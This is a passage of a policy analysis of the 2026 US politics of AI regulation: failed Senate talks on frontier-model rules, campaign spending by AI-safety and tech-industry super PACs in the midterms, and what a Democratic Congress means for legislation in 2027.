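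Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee gave him limited help, and on that day, at least, he was closer to its Democrats. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to stay ahead of China, although Ernst acknowledged "the fears that come along with" the technology. Of the Republicans, Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to Hawley's position, asking about transparency, incident reporting, fraud and harm to children. The Democrats wanted mandatory standards and reviews, and Andy Kim of New Jersey warned against relying on the companies' "empty declarations".

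### Why the talks failed

The Senate talks had already stalled that morning, so the accord did not end them. The prospect of a deal may have weakened them, though. Johnson had announced the White House meeting two weeks earlier, and senators who expected Trump to reach a deal with the companies had a reason to wait for it.

The failure to agree on a bill matters most. Thune controls the Senate floor, Cruz chairs the relevant committee and Klobuchar was negotiating for some of the Democrats, yet they did not publish a text in September, which they could have done even without time to pass it. Cruz attributed this to a lack of bipartisan agreement. He had an interest in blaming the other party, but reports from earlier in the month also describe a dispute about substance.

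Preemption was part of that dispute. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She might have accepted a stronger standard in exchange, so preemption alone need not have ended the talks. But it made the argument over testing harder to settle, because every concession Democrats made on testing also reduced what they would get for giving up the state laws.

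The alliance may have made this trade more difficult. For each Republican who rejected preemption on principle, the bill would need the vote of a Democrat, who would want stronger testing in return. The same senators who saved the state laws in 2025 could therefore make the strongest safety bill of 2026 harder to pass. There is no sign that Hawley or Blackburn did so in September, as the talks broke down before anyone had to vote. But safety advocates who want a power to block models will eventually have to decide how much state authority they would give up for it, and their populist partners may decide differently.

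Trump's opposition probably did more to remove the pressure for a deal than to prevent one directly. Thune kept negotiating after the "hoax" post, which suggests he did not regard it as a final veto. But Republicans had little to gain from a difficult compromise that the president might refuse to sign and Johnson would not bring up before the election. Trump's view also mattered to members who might otherwise have followed public opinion, because most Republican voters wanted safety rules but few considered them a high priority.

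The House had left in mid-September, so a bill that cleared the Senate later that month would have had to wait until after the election on 3 November. The calendar explains little else, because negotiators who were close to a deal could have announced an agreement and finished the work in November. Before the August recess, Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on the bill, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. This is some evidence against the view that work on child safety leads to work on frontier models, since here it took time away from that work.

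Democrats also had reasons to wait. Lieu had privately suggested to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they retook the House, and a majority would let them hold hearings and choose which bills reached the floor. But a new Congress would still face the filibuster and the same president, so waiting would help them less than it might seem. Their conduct also does not look much like stalling. Klobuchar stayed in the talks, Lieu and Trahan both had Republican partners, and House Democrats asked to postpone the recess, though that request carried little risk because Johnson was unlikely to grant it.

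### Congress after the election

Cruz had left open the possibility of a committee vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy was doubtful from the start, saying that a broad AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck too.

The principles Cantwell published in October gave Democrats their own bargaining position. By early December, much of the attention had moved to chip exports and the scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had signed the accord two months earlier.

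Congress had passed none of the six September proposals by 6 December 2026, four weeks before they were due to lapse.

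## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

While the Senate talks on frontier models were failing, donors on both sides of the AI dispute were spending money to shape the next Congress. One super PAC backed by safety donors spent almost $8 million on Republican contests. Four of its best-known candidates lost and one won. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the election gave Democrats control of Congress.

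### Who pays for outreach to the right

Most of the known money passes through Public First Action, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart's nonprofit. It funds a Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, which Stewart leads, and a Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy, which Carson leads. In July 2026 the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The $15 million is nearly twice what Defending Our Values spent on candidates.

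Four days after that announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was giving Public First Action a second $20 million, for a total of $40 million. The company says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, so many readers probably think the company paid for campaigns directly.

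The restriction has less effect than it seems to. Public First Action's organisers told Axios in June that they had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so more than $60 million came from other donors. By the end of September the nonprofit had passed about $23 million to its two party super PACs. It could cover all of that with other donors' money and spend Anthropic's gift on policy advertising that it would otherwise have had to fund from other sources.

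The other donors are mostly unknown. Transformer's campaign finance page *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the Republican super PAC of that name had raised $8.41 million by 30 September, 94% of it from another group, Public First Action. Named individuals gave about 2%, and the largest of their gifts was $100,000 from Jan Leike of Anthropic.

Anthropic's restriction does not cover personal donations by its staff. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and more than $2 million from his colleagues. None of Amodei's money appears to have reached Republican candidates by the end of September. The network's lead super PAC sent $300,000 to the Republican group Defending Our Values before his gift in May, and the group's filings show no later money from the super PAC.

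According to White's tracker, Anthropic is the network's chief funder. If the organisers' figures are right, Anthropic's $40 million is at most 40% of the total. It is still by far the largest gift from a named donor.

The Future of Life Institute paid for its own outreach, an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". Less is known about the finances of conservative groups that work on AI. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit can run advertisements about a candidate's record without naming its donors if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It only has to file a yearly total with the tax authorities. A safety donor or an AI company could therefore pay for a conservative group's advertising without outsiders knowing.

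### What the money buys

Public First Action began its search for candidates to support by sending a questionnaire to people running for Congress, governor and attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The questions covered transparency, children, the workforce, national security, whistleblower protection and the balance between federal and state rules. Most of these subjects appeal to both populists and safety advocates.

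Public First Action's first advertisement, in February, praised two of Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The AI bill was an awkward choice for a group that Reuters described as an opponent of federal efforts to quash state AI rules, because the bill would replace those rules with a single national rulebook. Blackburn also did not publish the draft until March, so nobody outside her office could check the text when the advertisement ran.

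The super PACs concentrated on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that Public First's network and its tech-right rival put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge's sources thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Primaries are also cheaper to influence because fewer people vote in them, and the winner in a safe seat is almost certain to reach Congress.

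A super PAC can influence a legislator's vote on a bill only by making the legislator grateful for past help or afraid of what the group might spend against them next time. That fear can also affect legislators in whose races the group never spends, which is why these groups advertise the size of their reserves.

### The tech right's money

The largest network on the other side is Leading the Future, which favors light regulation and preemption. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.6 million of spending across 50 races. Half of that, $18.8 million, supported Republicans, 2.7 times what Defending Our Values spent supporting its candidates.

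Advertisements from Leading the Future's network often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The network backed both men. According to a tracker kept by Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the AI industry, the network also spent $687,000 on Clay Fuller, who won Marjorie Taylor Greene's former seat in Georgia.

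Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that David Sacks was backing a separate group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Such a scorecard threatens politicians like Hawley more directly than advertising for a safe incumbent does.

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that Gage places among the tech right's allies, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates: Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three lost. Collins had cosponsored Blackburn's 2025 amendment to strike the moratorium, so this supposed ally of the tech right spent money to re-elect a senator who had helped defeat the tech right's main demand.

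The two camps sometimes backed the same candidate. In the Republican contest for Texas's 9th House district, both supported Alexandra Mealer and spent against Briscoe Cain. Both also spent on Kevin Hern's Senate race in Oklahoma, where American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had spent $220,617 by June, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The camps may have been buying goodwill from likely winners. A Republican who received safety money did not necessarily share the donors' aims.

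### Four losses and a win

Gage's post-election guide gives results for five Republicans whom Defending Our Values supported:

| Candidate | Race | Spent for the candidate | Spent against a Republican rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th House district | $1.49 million | – | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd House district | $960,000 | – | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer | Texas, 9th House district | $905,000 | $98,000 | Lost |
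| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th House district | $857,000 | $740,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 | – | Won |

The super PAC spent about $5 million, or 64% of its total spending, on the four losing races. It spent another $2.6 million on Hern, Celeste Maloy of Utah and John Cowan, whom Gage's list leaves out.

Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported although he is a Democrat. The race is the clearest case of a candidate backed by the tech right's money defeating one backed by safety money in a general election.

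Ricketts owes little to safety donors. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency companies' super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn, because Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee. That is about 50 times what Defending Our Values spent. Critics also called Ricketts, the one clear success, a friend of Big Tech. An advertisement attacked him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026).

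### Why the results say little about the money

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In a year like that, a Republican in a close district will often lose however well the advertising works. For example, if the national mood lowered the Republican margin by six points in an evenly divided district and a super PAC's advertisements raised it by one, the candidate would lose by five. In a list of wins and losses, that race would count as a failure even though the advertisements helped. A fair test would compare the backed candidates' margins with those of similar Republicans who got no help.

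Party explains the results better than funding does. These are the candidates Gage names as having had support in the general election, leaving out the tech right's wins in safe seats:

| Funder | Republicans who won | Democrats who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's network | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | 0 of 3 | – |

Among candidates who took AI safety money, one in 11 Republicans won, as did all five Democrats. Darline Graham of South Carolina, the Republican on whom Leading the Future spent the most, also lost. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The results for candidates who took safety money are therefore poor evidence of whether voters like or dislike AI safety.

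The timing of the spending weakens the inference further. The totals for De La Cruz, Marques and Singer were the same in late October as in December, so Defending Our Values apparently spent nothing more on them in the last days of the campaign. Its spending against Singer's and Mealer's Republican rivals can only have been meant to influence the nomination contests. All four losing candidates became nominees, and their losses in November do not show whether the money got them nominated.

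The network's Democratic arm has a better record when measured by candidates than by dollars spent. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists $18.49 million in spending, of which $15.03 million, or 81%, supported Alex Bores in a New York House primary. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. According to the headline of Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), the winner "told them both to get lost".

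Democrats did very well in November. Manny Rutinel won in Colorado, where the super PAC had spent $599,000 against the Republican, Gabe Evans. Brian Poindexter won in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, both with direct support. Scott Wiener won in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win.

Excluding the Bores race in New York, the network spent more than twice as much on Republican contests as on Democratic ones. The safety donors tried to build support in both parties, but Republicans had a very bad year.

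Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised winners in 86 of its 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A safety group could raise its win rate by giving small sums to incumbents who face no real opponent, without gaining much influence.

### Whether donors manufactured the conservative side

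Critics of the safety movement say that it uses its money to create the alarm it claims to reflect. In the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "helped seed a growing AI panic in Congress". Earle quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, who explained the motive by saying that regulation "hinders your competitors". The article is about Anthropic and Congress, but the populists face a similar suspicion, that people like Bannon supply a conservative voice for a campaign funded by technology fortunes.

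The dates count against the simple version. Defending Our Values registered with the election authorities on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed. Anthropic's first gift came in February 2026 and the conservative project in July. Most of the alliance's best-known conservatives had already taken a public position:

| Conservative | Early public position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Began work on the Kids Online Safety Act | 2022 |
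| Josh Hawley | Proposed licences for advanced AI models | 2023 |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Promised to vote against the moratorium | June 2025 |
| Steve Bannon | Turned his audience against the moratorium | June 2025 |
| Geoffrey Miller | Spoke against superintelligence at NatCon | September 2025 |
| Glenn Beck | Signed the Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 |
| Amy Kremer | Took the chair of Humans First | Spring 2026 |

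The table gives stronger evidence for some people than for others that their views did not come from the safety groups' money or outreach. Hawley's position predates nearly everything the safety groups did to reach conservatives. Beck's first entry is his signature on a text that the Future of Life Institute wrote, so he could have held the view for years or come to it through the institute's outreach. Miller belongs to both the effective altruism movement and the right, and nobody needed to pay him to bring arguments from one to the other.

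Some funding for AI safety advocacy predates November 2025. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI was already advertising to conservatives by then. A critic can fairly say that he is paid to argue for AI safety, but lobbyists for the tech right are also paid, and Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, presents its own organising as a grassroots movement.

Humans First, which relaunched as a conservative group about a month after it began, raises the most doubt about whether the alliance is genuine. Safety advocates plainly helped design it to appeal to a particular audience. That does not make the audience's opinions insincere, since half of Republicans distrusted the AI companies before the group existed.

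Anthropic also seems an unlikely funder of the populists, because Humans First toured the country campaigning against data centres, which the company needs to train its models. This reasoning is weaker for donors who own no AI company, since some of them would welcome slower construction. Gage found that MAGA populists had no super PAC money in play in 2026, so the election money went to candidates whom the movement's strategists chose, and little of it reached the populists.

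Campaign money can determine which conservative demands people hear. Public First Action promotes transparency and oversight, so conservatives who want those policies will get airtime more easily than conservatives who want to ban superintelligence. Over several years, this could shift the alliance's public demands towards what large donors prefer, even if nobody changes their views in exchange for money.

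Anthropic itself has instead approached the right through the White House. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes co-founder Tom Brown as the company's main channel to the administration. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began donating to Republicans in April, about two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Shultz calls it a "conveniently timed rebrand". A company making peace with Trump has less reason to encourage the populists who criticise him over AI.

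### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Senate control requires at least 51 seats for a party that does not hold the vice presidency, since Vance breaks ties. That changes how many Republicans each task needs:

| Task in the Senate | Republicans needed with 47 Democrats | Republicans needed with 51 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
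| Strike a provision from a budget bill | 4 | 0 |
| End a filibuster on an ordinary bill | 13 | 9 |
| Override a presidential veto | 20 | 16 |

Any further Democratic seats would lower the last two figures by one each.

The populists' most valuable contribution in 2025 was a handful of votes to remove a preemption clause from a budget bill. A Democratic majority can keep such a clause out without Republican votes because it writes the bill. Republican votes now matter mainly for passing laws, where the alliance has had much less success. Trump can still veto bills and act against state laws by executive order.

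Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanships because the majority party chairs every subcommittee. He can at best become the senior Republican on the two panels where he held his hearings on chatbots and on AI agents. He will still be able to question witnesses, but not to summon them or set the subject. His term runs until 2031. Richard Blumenthal, his partner on S. 2938, moves into the majority and could take over as lead sponsor, although a bill under a Democrat's name may put off some Republicans.

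Hawley will have fewer Republican allies in the Senate. Collins lost. Blackburn, the only other Republican on the frontier bill, ran for governor of Tennessee and could not hold both offices. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, who opposed the moratorium, were not up for election, and neither has joined Hawley's AI bills. Ricketts, who cosponsored the GUARD Act, returns. Hawley also needs a new partner for the AI LEAD Act because Dick Durbin did not run again. Juliana Stratton won Durbin's Illinois seat.

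The change in committee chairs matters more for frontier AI rules than the election losses do. Ted Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 stalled, and Maria Cantwell, who favours federal testing, is in line to replace him. Supporters of compulsory testing will have a better chance of a hearing and a committee vote in 2027 than they had under Republican control. They will still need nine Republican votes on the Senate floor.

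### The argument among Republicans

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that Republicans lost ground on AI safety and can win the issue by 2028 if they write Trump's accord into law. The proposal is shrewd because a senator could vote for it as a show of loyalty to the president.

A law could help Hawley and the safety groups by making the companies' audits compulsory and punishing companies that stopped them. It could also settle the matter on the companies' terms, with auditors who check only that a company's own controls work. But Democrats would write the first draft, and if nine Republicans wanted a law named after the accord, Cantwell and Amy Klobuchar could offer them one that added government testers.

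Other Republicans can reasonably doubt that AI hurt them much, given how few voters named it as their main reason. But Democrats spent heavily on the theme. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements on "tech accountability" and cites estimates of $60 million in spending, compared with two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns test their messages before paying for them, so this much advertising is some evidence that the theme worked. However, many of the advertisements were about electricity bills, tax breaks and donors, which a law on frontier models would not address.

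One of them attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, over her support from an AI super PAC. She was on the tech right's side of the dispute, but voters may not distinguish between one AI company's money and another's. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, Republicans could start to refuse help from Public First's network too, because Anthropic is the network's best-known donor.

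The tech right is also staying involved in the party. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future told reporters that it was committed to several elections and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". It had just over $20 million left after the vote, while Defending Our Values had $633,000 at the end of September. Public First Action could give Defending Our Values more money, but until then a Republican who votes for strict rules on frontier models faces an opposing group in the next primary with much more money than the group that might help.
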